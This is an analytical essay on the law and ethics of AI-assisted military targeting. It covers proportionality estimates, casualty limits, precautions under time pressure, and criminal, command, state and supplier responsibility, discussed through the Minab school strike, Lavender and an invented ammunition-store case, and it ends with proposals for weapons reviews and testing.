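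These are estimates of facts, so investigators can compare them with what happened. They can be badly wrong. *Mistakes in War* (2024) discusses strikes in which forces failed to detect civilians, set off secondary explosions, or released a weapon before a civilian entered the target area. Secondary explosions are a particular concern at the warehouse because, if the label "ammunition store" is correct, the building may explode with far more force than the shell, and an estimate based on the shell alone will be too low.

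An average can also hide a difference that matters. Suppose one attack would certainly kill four civilians, and another has a 10% chance of killing 40 people who may be sheltering in a cellar. The average is four in both cases. But in the second case a soldier or a drone might be able to find out whether anyone is in the cellar, and a commander who sees only "4" has no reason to ask for that check.

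No simulation can establish how many lives a given military advantage is worth. Vestner cites a computational model that assigns numerical weights to civilian harm and military advantage and also includes probabilities. A person has to supply these numbers, as with the weights in weapon assignment.

Experts do not agree on how many civilian casualties are legitimate either. *Study Reveals*, an article from the Israel Democracy Institute, describes an experiment by Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and others. They gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public, and asked how many civilian casualties would be legitimate. The experts' answers varied widely. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had hoped experts would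 help them find a coefficient for converting military value into permitted casualties, "but they couldn't".

The study, *Unreliable Protection* (2020), also found that experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the relevant factors. They apparently knew what should raise or lower the number of acceptable deaths, but not what number to start from. An AI program trained on American officers' answers would allow more deaths than one trained on Israeli officers' answers, and neither result could be treated as the legal limit. But leaving the decision to people means accepting that their judgement varies a great deal from person to person. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the institute, would therefore concentrate on the process before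 an attack and the investigation after it.

### Dorsey's critique of quantification

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey thinks that relying on numbers can do harm even when a person makes the final decision. Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, uses the term "quantification logics" for translating complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical or statistical models. Militaries did this before AI. During the Vietnam War, the US military scored hamlets on measures such as enemy presence and government control, but the scores were based on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports.

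Dorsey worries mainly about how a numerical estimate affects the person who reads it. If the screen shows three expected deaths, a commander who then hears about the family next door may adjust that figure slightly instead of reassessing from the beginning, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Harms that are hard to count, such as the loss of a livelihood, may drop out of the assessment altogether. Levels of harm that a headquarters accepts in one round of targeting can become normal in the next. Officers who rely on the estimates for long enough may lose the ability to do the assessment themselves.

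The evidence for this is indirect. It comes from military history and other professions, including a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. This evidence makes the risk plausible but does not show how much an estimate changes what commanders approve.

A good reply is that estimates discipline judgement. "Light civilian presence" might mean two people to one officer and 20 to another, and nobody can later prove either of them wrong. A written estimate can be checked, so a headquarters that keeps finding six bodies where it predicted two will know that it has a problem. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) itself recommends comparing expected harm with actual harm and correcting methods that consistently miss, which requires such records. It also accepts that AI tools can help protect civilians in some cases.

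The two positions are compatible if the software provides only factual estimates, such as "two to nine people, cellar not checked", and the commander judges whether the strike is proportionate. Software that shows a green light marked "proportionate" is answering a question on which 289 experts could not agree.

### Casualty limits set in advance

Some forces have gone further and set a limit on expected civilian casualties before the target is known. The American version was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which Adams defines as the maximum number of possible civilian and non-combatant casualties per strike that a particular decision-maker may authorise. If an officer's limit is five and the estimate is six, the decision goes to a superior. According to Defense Daily, these values became common during the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and the Pentagon removed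 them from its doctrine in 2018.

Such a limit can protect civilians by sending the hardest cases to more senior people. With a limit of zero, a junior officer could not approve any strike they expected to kill a civilian.

Two officers told Abraham in the Lavender investigation that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative the system had marked, and that on several occasions it authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. The Israeli military replied that it assesses the expected advantage and harm for each target individually and does not approve strikes by category. If the officers are right, the army used these limits as permission to strike, when they should be used to decide who must review the case.

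Permission cannot replace an assessment of each attack. The invented cases below all involve an ammunition store and a limit of five civilian deaths.

| What is in the store | Expected deaths | Within the limit? | What the limit ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen old shells that fit no working gun | 4 | Yes | Almost no advantage, so four deaths would probably be excessive |
| Rockets that a unit will fire at a town tonight | 7 | No | An advantage that might justify the attack |
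| A large stock of shells, next to a workshop that closes at six | 5 | Yes | Waiting until evening would spare all five |

The third attack could be unlawful even if five deaths would not be excessive, because the attacker could have avoided them. A category limit also depends on the target belonging in the category. If one name in ten on a list is wrong, one strike in ten has no military advantage to weigh against the bystanders it kills, and the officer applying the limit does not know which strike that is.

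In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) rejects the charge that using these values is a war crime, because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires a particular state of mind. That may well be right, but an attack can break the Protocol without being a crime under the statute, which covers only harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" advantage.

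### Cumulative harm

When software produces targets quickly, the total harm can be large even if each strike looks acceptable. Suppose that each of 1,000 strikes has a 10% chance of killing one civilian. The campaign will kill about 100 civilians, but software that rounds to whole numbers will show zero expected deaths for each strike.

It is unsettled whether the proportionality rule covers the 100. The rule applies to "an attack", and *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) devotes a section to that notion. If each strike is a separate attack, the rule's wording does not require anyone to add up the results. But states that want to count the advantage of a whole operation, as the word "overall" in the Rome Statute may permit, would struggle to explain why they count the harm one strike at a time.

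Assessing each strike in light of what earlier strikes have done would solve part of the problem. Destroying one of a district's ten bakeries is an inconvenience, but destroying the last may leave people without bread, so a commander should expect much more harm from the tenth strike than from the first. The military advantage can change too, for instance if the enemy has no guns left to fire its shells. Software could track these changes more easily than a person could, provided that someone asks for this.

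The duty of constant care is a better basis for assessing the total. Article 57(1) applies to "the conduct of military operations", which is wider than a single attack. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, says the duty applies throughout an operation and generally requires more as the risk to civilians rises. If a headquarters knows that the deaths it rounded to zero for individual strikes add up to 100, it should therefore at least examine the pattern and change what it can. But the duty doesn't set a maximum, so it doesn't settle when a series of lawful strikes becomes unlawful.

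### Weapons, timing, warnings and cancellation

Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, before they weigh any harm that remains. For the warehouse, that could mean using a smaller warhead, changing the angle of approach, or waiting for the workshop to close. Under Article 57(3), if several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A fast register makes this duty more demanding, because a commander who would otherwise know of only one depot, and have no choice to make, may well find a safer way to stop the same guns among 50 new targets a day.

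Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Nobody can empty a large ammunition store in an hour, so an attacker can warn people nearby and still destroy most of the munitions, but a warning to people near a loaded truck would probably give the driver time to move it.

An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, published remarks in which one speaker described precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes into it. The speaker said the duty falls on people with the authority and practical ability to act, and rejected some states' view that certain precautions concern only higher levels of command.

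Software can weaken that practical ability. Suppose a commander approves the strike on the warehouse at six in the evening, a drone films children in the yard at nine, and the guns are due to fire at ten. If the new footage lowers the building's score in the register but sends no message to the battery, the gunners can still stop the strike but do not know they have a reason to. A system that sends targets to the guns within seconds should send cancellations just as fast.

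### "Feasible" when the attacker sets the pace

Most of these duties require only what is feasible, and less is feasible when a force has little time. Human Rights Watch argues that a party that shortens the time for checks by choosing an AI-enabled method cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This is an interpretation, because the Protocol does not directly address time pressure that a party creates for itself, but without this interpretation an army could reduce its obligations by adopting faster software.

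Speed is sometimes a real military need. If an enemy gun is shelling a town, more people there may die during ten extra minutes of checking. Whether speed was needed depends on what the force would have lost by waiting. If the target was a warehouse that it had watched for three weeks, it would usually have lost nothing.

Suppose software nominates 60 targets an hour and five reviewers each need ten minutes per target. Together they can review 30 an hour, so after eight hours 240 targets are waiting. The commander can let them wait, find more reviewers, or cut each review to five minutes. If the backlog is the only reason for shortening the reviews, the ten-minute review was still feasible.

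Faster software can also free up time for precautions. Human Rights Watch mentions Project ASGARD, a British prototype that soldiers tried out in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters say it cuts targeting from hours or days to minutes. If a force found a target an hour sooner and spent half of that hour checking for civilians, those civilians would be safer than before. The British army, however, presents the gain as a way to double its lethality. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, acknowledges that rapid target generation can be seen as falling short of the duty of precautions, but responds that Israel's usual approval procedures still apply. How well those procedures work depends on how much time they are given.

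Vestner suggests that armed forces could also quantify feasibility. For example, a precaution that conflicted sharply with military needs might count as infeasible if it had less than a 20% chance of preventing harm. But a fixed percentage ignores how many people a precaution could save. A check with a 15% chance of saving 40 people would fail the test, even though it would save six on average, while a check with a 25% chance of saving one person would pass.

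### Whether commanders must use AI

Article 57 requires all feasible precautions and names no particular technology, so it applies to a program that finds people in satellite images just as it applies to a pair of binoculars. If an AI tool would reduce civilian harm, it seems to follow that a commander must use it.

The factual premise, that these tools reduce civilian harm, is much weaker. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says AI could help militaries improve their record. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the British campaign group Article 36, objects that imagined benefits should not outweigh the actual pattern, which has been more attacks with little human evaluation. The comparison in Somalia found no sign of a reduction in civilian harm. The answer also depends on whether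 one counts deaths per strike or total deaths. If a tool halves the expected deaths per strike from two to one but raises the number of strikes from 100 to 300, total expected deaths rise from 200 to 300.

Using the tool must also be feasible, and a commander cannot use software that her army has not bought. Marguiles (2025) argues in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the state bears part of this burden because constant care includes systemic efforts to reduce harm, and lists access to AI among the remedies needed. The Protocol does not expressly require states to buy such tools. No one can know that a tool reduces harm before testing it, and Human Rights Watch believes that adoption has outpaced testing so badly that states should stop basing targeting decisions on AI for now.

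The duty to take feasible precautions can require a commander to use software, but only in narrow circumstances. If a tested program is already available to her, can compare the strike list with current maps of schools and clinics in five minutes, and nothing is lost by waiting, she would struggle to justify skipping the check. The duty does not extend to using a register that searches for new suspects, because finding more people to attack is not a precaution. It can also require a commander to stop relying on a tool. If reviews of earlier strikes show that the software regularly misses people in cellars, the feasible precaution may be to ignore its estimate and send someone to look.

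## Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

If nobody goes to look and the shells kill a family sheltering in the cellar, their relatives may want to know who deserves blame, who should stand trial and who must compensate them. Each question has its own test, and the answers may be different people or organisations.

| Responsibility | Who can bear it | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Anyone who contributed | Enough control over what happened, and knowledge of the risk or a careless failure to find out |
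| Criminal | An individual | Taking part in a crime with the state of mind the law requires |
| Command | A commander or civilian superior | Failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the superior knew of or should have known of |
| State | A state | Conduct that counts as the state's own and breaches an international obligation |
| Supplier | A company | A defective product or careless work that caused harm, with no immunity in the way |

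In a hypothetical case, an army rents a register from a company. In tests, nine in ten buildings that it scored above 0.75 were ammunition stores, but only half of those it scored between 0.65 and 0.75 were. After a unit complains about missed stores, a developer at the company lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65. He has seen the test results but tells no commander. The screen shows labels without scores, so a grain store that scores 0.68 appears as a "probable ammunition store". A drone films trucks arriving there at night, and a commander approves a strike that kills six people.

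### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can change its own rules while it is in use.
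3. Neither its maker nor its operator can then fully predict or control what it does.
4. For some of the harm it causes, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Robert Sparrow (2007) made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses targets for reasons that its programmers and commanders neither set nor foresee.
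3. The programmers cannot fairly answer for those choices, especially if they warned that the weapon might choose badly.
4. The commander cannot fairly answer for them either, because the commander's orders did not determine them.
5. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Nobody can answer for the deaths, so using the weapon is unjust.

Sparrow's first premise is demanding. People also die in war from mechanical faults that no inspection could have found, and few would say that this alone makes the fighting unjust. A weaker premise, that someone must answer for accepting the risk, is easier to defend, but Sparrow's conclusion does not follow from it.

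Matthias's argument is about control, and approval gives little control to someone who doesn't know what she is approving. The fourth step can therefore hold for decision support, even though it seems to fail because a person approves each target. The commander in the invented case could have stopped the strike, but she thought the label was right nine times in ten, when for that building it was no more likely to be right than wrong. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision at Minab, although Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site.

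Her ignorance at least partly excuses her, but it leaves no gap in responsibility, because the developer knew the error rate. A gap would arise only if nobody had been careless. For example, the model might retrain itself overnight and become much less accurate in a way that no reasonable test could have caught by morning. That could happen to a decision-support system as easily as to a weapon. Even then, someone chose to let the model retrain itself in wartime and to use the new version untested. A gap is therefore possible, but much narrower than the argument suggests.

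### Where the blame should go

That answer relies on the principle that someone who deploys an unpredictable tool can be held responsible for the kind of harm it was likely to do, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake. Similarly, the owner of a half-trained guard dog cannot excuse a bite by saying he didn't know whom the dog would bite. But if the army tested the tool well and had good reason to use it, the people who deployed it may deserve little blame for a mistake, though they must still explain it and compensate for it.

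Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Matthias and Sparrow argue that no single candidate has enough control, but two people who push a car off a cliff are both to blame even if neither could have moved it alone. Minab seems to fit shared responsibility better than a responsibility gap. An analyst recorded the changes at the site in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database, reviewers left the database unchanged, and planners attacked without catching the error. Lawfare urged investigators to also consider whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's dismantling of civilian-harm safeguards had helped to make the attack possible. The practical danger is that each contributor blames the others.

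The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

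In the invented case, the commander signed the strike order, while the developer's change is in a settings file, so an inquiry could easily stop at the commander. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If so, blaming those people would miss whoever set the pace. People can also blame the AI, which protects everyone who chose, configured and trusted the software. Elish warns that people tend to place blame where it may not belong, but this doesn't refute the gap argument.

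### Intent, honest mistakes and recklessness

A person can be to blame for an unlawful strike without being guilty of a crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility, unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and knowledge includes awareness that a circumstance exists. The most obvious charge for a strike on a school or a grain store is "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", so a prosecutor would have to show that the accused meant to attack a civilian building as such.

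An officer who honestly believes a false label does not intend to carry out an unlawful strike. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if the accused therefore lacked the required state of mind, and the article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. Judges may still refuse to believe that an absurd mistake was honest, or may infer knowledge if an officer deliberately avoided opening a file.

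Much therefore depends on whether recklessness is enough. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without justification, whereas a negligent person should have noticed the risk but didn't. An officer who thinks "this could well be a school" and fires anyway is reckless, but if the thought never occurs to her, she is at most negligent.

ICC judges have disagreed about whether knowingly running a risk can satisfy Article 30 of the Rome Statute. A pre-trial chamber in the Lubanga case accepted in 2007 that it could. Another chamber rejected that reading in the Bemba case in 2009, and in 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga required virtual certainty about the result. Additional Protocol I is broader. It criminalises certain attacks committed "wilfully", and in the Galić case of 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this word covers recklessness but not negligence.

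Commentators on Minab differ partly because they start from different bodies of law. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* applies the Rome Statute and concludes that a mistake based on outdated data falls well short of a war crime if nobody in the targeting chain knew the building was a school. Human Rights Watch's statement on the strike, *Iran*, defines war crimes as serious violations that individuals commit deliberately or recklessly. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) notes that recklessness "has been considered an appropriate standard". Amnesty International (2026) also treats a recklessly launched indiscriminate attack as grounds for a war-crimes investigation.

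In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the US "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", as quoted in the Antiwar.com article *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence". It also found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

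*The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) finds the mission's reasoning unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that the charge of an "indiscriminate" attack suggests the attacker did not aim at anything in particular, but the missiles hit the building they were meant to hit. The legal definition also covers attacks "not directed at a specific military objective", and a school is not one. On that reading, though, every sincere misidentification would be an indiscriminate attack, and only the accused's state of mind would distinguish crimes from accidents.

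The other difficulty is identifying one person who had the required state of mind. Criminal courts convict people, and a state cannot be reckless in the way a person can. A prosecutor cannot prove a guilty mind by combining one person's knowledge with another's decision. The analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 did not order the strike, and nobody has publicly shown that those who ordered it knew what the analyst had seen.

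Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues that although failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo thinks the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to argue that targeting staff had not at least consciously accepted the risk. That seems too quick, because an officer with only old images might not have seen a school. But if the file showed that its newest image was seven years old, the officer knew that nobody had looked for seven years, and approving the strike anyway begins to look reckless. If the screen did not show the date, the case for recklessness is much weaker.

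The number of missiles could also matter. Just Security describes three strikes in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the children into a prayer room, which the second strike hit. Erfan, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, reports two missiles. If anyone learned after the first impact that children were inside and could still have stopped the later strikes, that person's state of mind had changed. If the missiles were all in flight on preset courses, no one may have been able to stop the later ones.

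A trial at the ICC is unlikely. The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, and Iran had not joined when the war began, so the court would probably need Iran's consent or a referral from the Security Council, where the US has a veto. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the UN mission cannot bring criminal cases. Just Security's article suggests that dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military code, is a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that an identifiable service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The charge applies only to people in uniform. This may matter because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the outdated classification, employs many civilians.

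In the invented case, the commander would probably escape an ICC conviction because she honestly believed the label. The developer's liability is less clear. If his change added 20 buildings and half were civilian, he could be practically certain that the list now contained civilian buildings, but not that anyone would attack them, since he expected staff to check each one. The case against him would be stronger if he knew that staff approved almost everything. But under Article 25, a person is liable for assisting a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and his purpose was to find ammunition. He may therefore fall outside the statute even if he was reckless in the ordinary sense.

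### What a commander must know

The Cove uses "command responsibility" for a commander's duty to answer for AI recommendations from a system she did not build and cannot fully audit. In criminal law, the term more narrowly means a superior's liability for failing to stop or punish crimes by subordinates. It therefore concerns the officers above a commander who personally approves a strike, while she answers for the strike under the ordinary rules on intent.

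Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, suppress them where necessary and report them. Under Article 86, superiors can face criminal or disciplinary responsibility if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

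Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets different tests for military commanders and civilian superiors. A military commander is liable if she knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" that forces under her effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes. Just Security's article applies the civilian test to the military commanders at Minab, which makes the case against them look somewhat harder to prove than it is.

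The "had information" and "should have known" tests can lead to different results. In the Čelebići case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the first test requires a superior to have had information that put him on notice, though he need not have read it. Judges in the Bemba case understood "should have known" as a more active duty to find out what one's forces are doing. Suppose a weekly report in a general's inbox shows that a third of recent strikes hit the wrong kind of building. Under either test, not having opened it is a poor excuse. If nobody compiled such a report, a prosecutor would have little to support a case under Article 86, but under Article 28 could ask why the general never requested one.

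Even with better information, Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and software is not a subordinate. If the officer who approved the strike made an honest mistake and committed no crime, her superiors are not liable for it under that article. Article 86 is wider because it refers to breaches and includes disciplinary responsibility. At Minab, the public evidence does not show that senior commanders had a warning about the school before the strike. They could still face questions about what they did afterwards, since the duty to repress breaches continues after an attack.

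In the invented case, the generals did not know about the new threshold. But if alerts had risen by half overnight, careful headquarters staff would have asked why, and after the first wrong strike the generals would have had notice of a problem. The Cove proposes flagging recommendations from a recently updated model, with each flag triggering extra documentation and a later review. Such a flag would have protected civilians and given the commander a reason to ask about the change. If she had ignored the flag, her ignorance of the change would have been harder to excuse.

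### When a state is responsible and nobody is guilty

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct by its armed forces counts as its own, even if soldiers exceed their orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its forces. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it accepted the same rule in the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907.

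Whether carelessness matters depends on the obligation. Just Security's article treats distinction as an objective duty, so a strike aimed at a civilian building breaches it on its face. The article also notes that the US regards a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military as sufficient. Much of this dispute does not arise under the duty to take precautions, because that duty concerns the checking itself. Failing to check a fixed site whose conversion was publicly visible is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible" to verify it.

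Small failures can also add up to a breach by the state, even if no single person knew everything. At Minab, the analyst, the reviewers and the planners might each have an excuse, but the United States still failed to check a building it could easily have checked. On the reported facts, the case for state responsibility is therefore considerably stronger than the case against any named individual. Bo adds that if someone fed outdated data into an AI platform and failed to configure its warnings about old data, that failure would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

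The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical strike. The developer works for a company, but soldiers fired the shells, so the attack counts as the state's conduct. The commander's belief may have been reasonable, but it is much harder to argue that the army took every feasible precaution when it let a contractor change a live threshold without notice.

A responsible state owes full reparation, which Human Rights Watch says includes compensation, rehabilitation and other appropriate redress. The state may also have to restore what it can, acknowledge the wrong and give assurances that it will not happen again. For Minab, that could mean paying the families, caring for the injured, rebuilding the school and checking other old entries in the target database. The UN mission called for reparations, but its report is not legally binding. The United States might instead pay without admitting legal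 liability, as it did after its warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

The state must also investigate. According to Just Security's article, a credible allegation of a serious violation is enough to trigger the duty, and US military rules separately require an inquiry. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) lists what an inquiry should establish, including who was in the building, whether any of them were not civilians, which munition hit it, how its fuse was set, and what the mission records and video show. If software helped to choose the target, investigators also need its settings from that day. Without them, an inquiry into the invented strike would probably find that the commander was careful and the drone footage plausible, but would not be able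 to explain what went wrong.

The Pentagon opened its formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* says that this type of inquiry can lead to disciplinary sanctions, but that individuals are unlikely to face any. In May, Admiral Cooper said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The same article reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times without reply. Just Security's article argues that the law requires an independent and publicly disclosed investigation. The customary rule it cites requires states to investigate alleged war crimes and, if appropriate, prosecute suspects, but does not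 mention publication. An unpublished inquiry may therefore satisfy the wording of that rule, although the families would have no way to know whether it was honest.

### The company that made the software

A supplier can face civil claims for a defective product or careless work, and its staff can face criminal charges if they knowingly help commit a crime. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to concentration camps, because he knew the gas was being used to kill people. The ICC tries only individuals, so it could not try a supplier company. An ordinary vendor of targeting software would say that it expected lawful use, which is a good defence until the vendor learns of unlawful use.

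Civil claims are difficult too, at least in American courts. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, relatives sued the United States and several companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992, reasoning that the law imposes no duty of care in combat towards people who are targeted, even by mistake. The US Supreme Court had already ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

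Nobody has shown that a defect in Maven caused the strike at Minab. If Maven displayed the government's outdated classification, it may have worked as designed. Bo says such platforms have functions to flag old data. If Maven had these functions and staff did not use them, the fault lies mainly with the military. If Maven lacked them, relatives could argue that the design was defective, but they would still have to overcome *Koohi*.

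The company in the invented case could not easily rely on *Boyle*, because the software no longer used the 0.75 threshold the army had approved and the company gave no warning about the error rate it had measured. The relatives of the six dead might still lose because the strike took place in combat. The army could have a better claim, since its contract may entitle it to damages for an unauthorised change. The company might then have to pay the army, which fired the shells, and owe the families nothing.

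## Weapons reviews, military policy and legislative oversight

The army in the invented case had approved a threshold of 0.75, but no rule required another review when the developer lowered it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine, before using it, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify who should do this or how, and states need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

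### Whether a register needs a review

The case against reviewing a register is that it only holds information. Armies have never sent maps, binoculars or card indexes of enemy units for weapons review, and a unit could use the same register to plan a water delivery. The law already governs the decision to attack, and lawyers who had to review every database would have less time to review explosive weapons.

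The reply is that "means or method" must cover more than weapons. A force that chooses whom to attack by taking everyone who scores above 0.75 and then listening for a male voice is using a method of fighting. The officer who approves each strike is also poorly placed to notice that the software is wrong about half the people it flags in one district, because that officer sees one entry at a time.

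The reply seems more convincing, but it applies to particular uses of the software, not the software itself. A register that nominates targets should have a review, while one that only helps drivers avoid bad roads probably doesn't need one. Reviews will usually attach conditions. A lawyer might find a register acceptable for deciding where to send a drone, but not for nominating people as targets in a district where half the flags are wrong. A state that rejects this reading of Article 36 can still order the same review as a matter of policy.

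### When the software changes after its review

Unlike a shell, a register may change considerably within months of passing its review. New observations arrive every night, and a review would be useless if each one cancelled it. Retraining matters more, because the model may then give the same driver a different score on the same facts. Moving the threshold changes who is on the list without altering the model. If the army takes the register to another country, the old error rates may no longer hold, even though the code is the same.

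Reviewers could decide in advance which changes would end their approval. They could keep 2,000 past cases with known answers, never let the developers train on them, and test every new version on them. If the share of wrong flags in any district rose above an agreed limit, or if anyone changed the threshold, the approval would lapse until the reviewers had reviewed the system again. They would need to replace the cases from time to time because the enemy's habits change.

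American legislators have noticed the problem, but their proposals favour speed. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft of part of the annual defence policy bill, would require the Pentagon to write procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes" to software, models or data. The committee calls this "rapid revalidation" in its summary, which implies testing the system again, but the clause mentions only fielding. Another section aims to have new AI models running on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. Thirty days is enough time to test a new model on archived cases, if someone has kept them with the right answers, but not to collect many new ones.

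### What a useful review would test

A single accuracy figure can hide a place where the register fails. In this invented test, staff checked 1,000 flags by other means.

| Place | Flags checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Hill villages | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A commander who knew only the 90% figure would trust the register in the villages, where most of its flags are wrong. Testers should therefore report results separately for each place and each group of people the register will cover.

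They also need enough cases. If testers run a number of confirmed civilians through the software and it flags none of them, they can be about 95% confident that

true rate of wrong flags < 3 ÷ number of civilians tested

If a test on 300 civilians produces no wrong flags, it shows only that the rate of wrong flags is below 1%. The 90% accuracy reported for Lavender would have required a rate of about one in 600, and showing that would take about 1,800 confirmed civilians with no wrong flags. The civilians would have to come from the population the register covers. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). A test range with only tanks on it can't show how often the software mistakes a civilian for a fighter. Another Just Security article argues for testing whether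 targeting software recognises protected emblems.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and would allow a waiver only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. Maven's early models would not have qualified, because they recognised objects far less reliably than analysts did. Even software that matched the human error rate would make ten times as many mistakes if it handled ten times as many targets.

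If the army has kept old entries, it can easily measure how quickly they go out of date. Staff can recheck buildings whose function they confirmed a year ago and count how many have changed. If 1% of entries become false each month, the share still correct after *n* months is 0.99*ⁿ*, or about 89% after a year and 43% after seven years, the reported age of the images behind the Minab strike. A review could use such a curve to set an expiry date, after which an entry could not support a nomination until someone had looked at the site again.

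A weapons review that tested only the software would miss what people do with it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. An exercise could measure this. Suppose testers hide 20 false entries among 200, and reviewers catch 16 of them when given half an hour per entry but only five when given 90 seconds. The army would then know roughly how many more false entries reviewers miss at the faster pace, and the weapons review could set a minimum time per entry. The exercise should also test reviewers at the end of a long shift. A bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the performance and skills of the people who use it.

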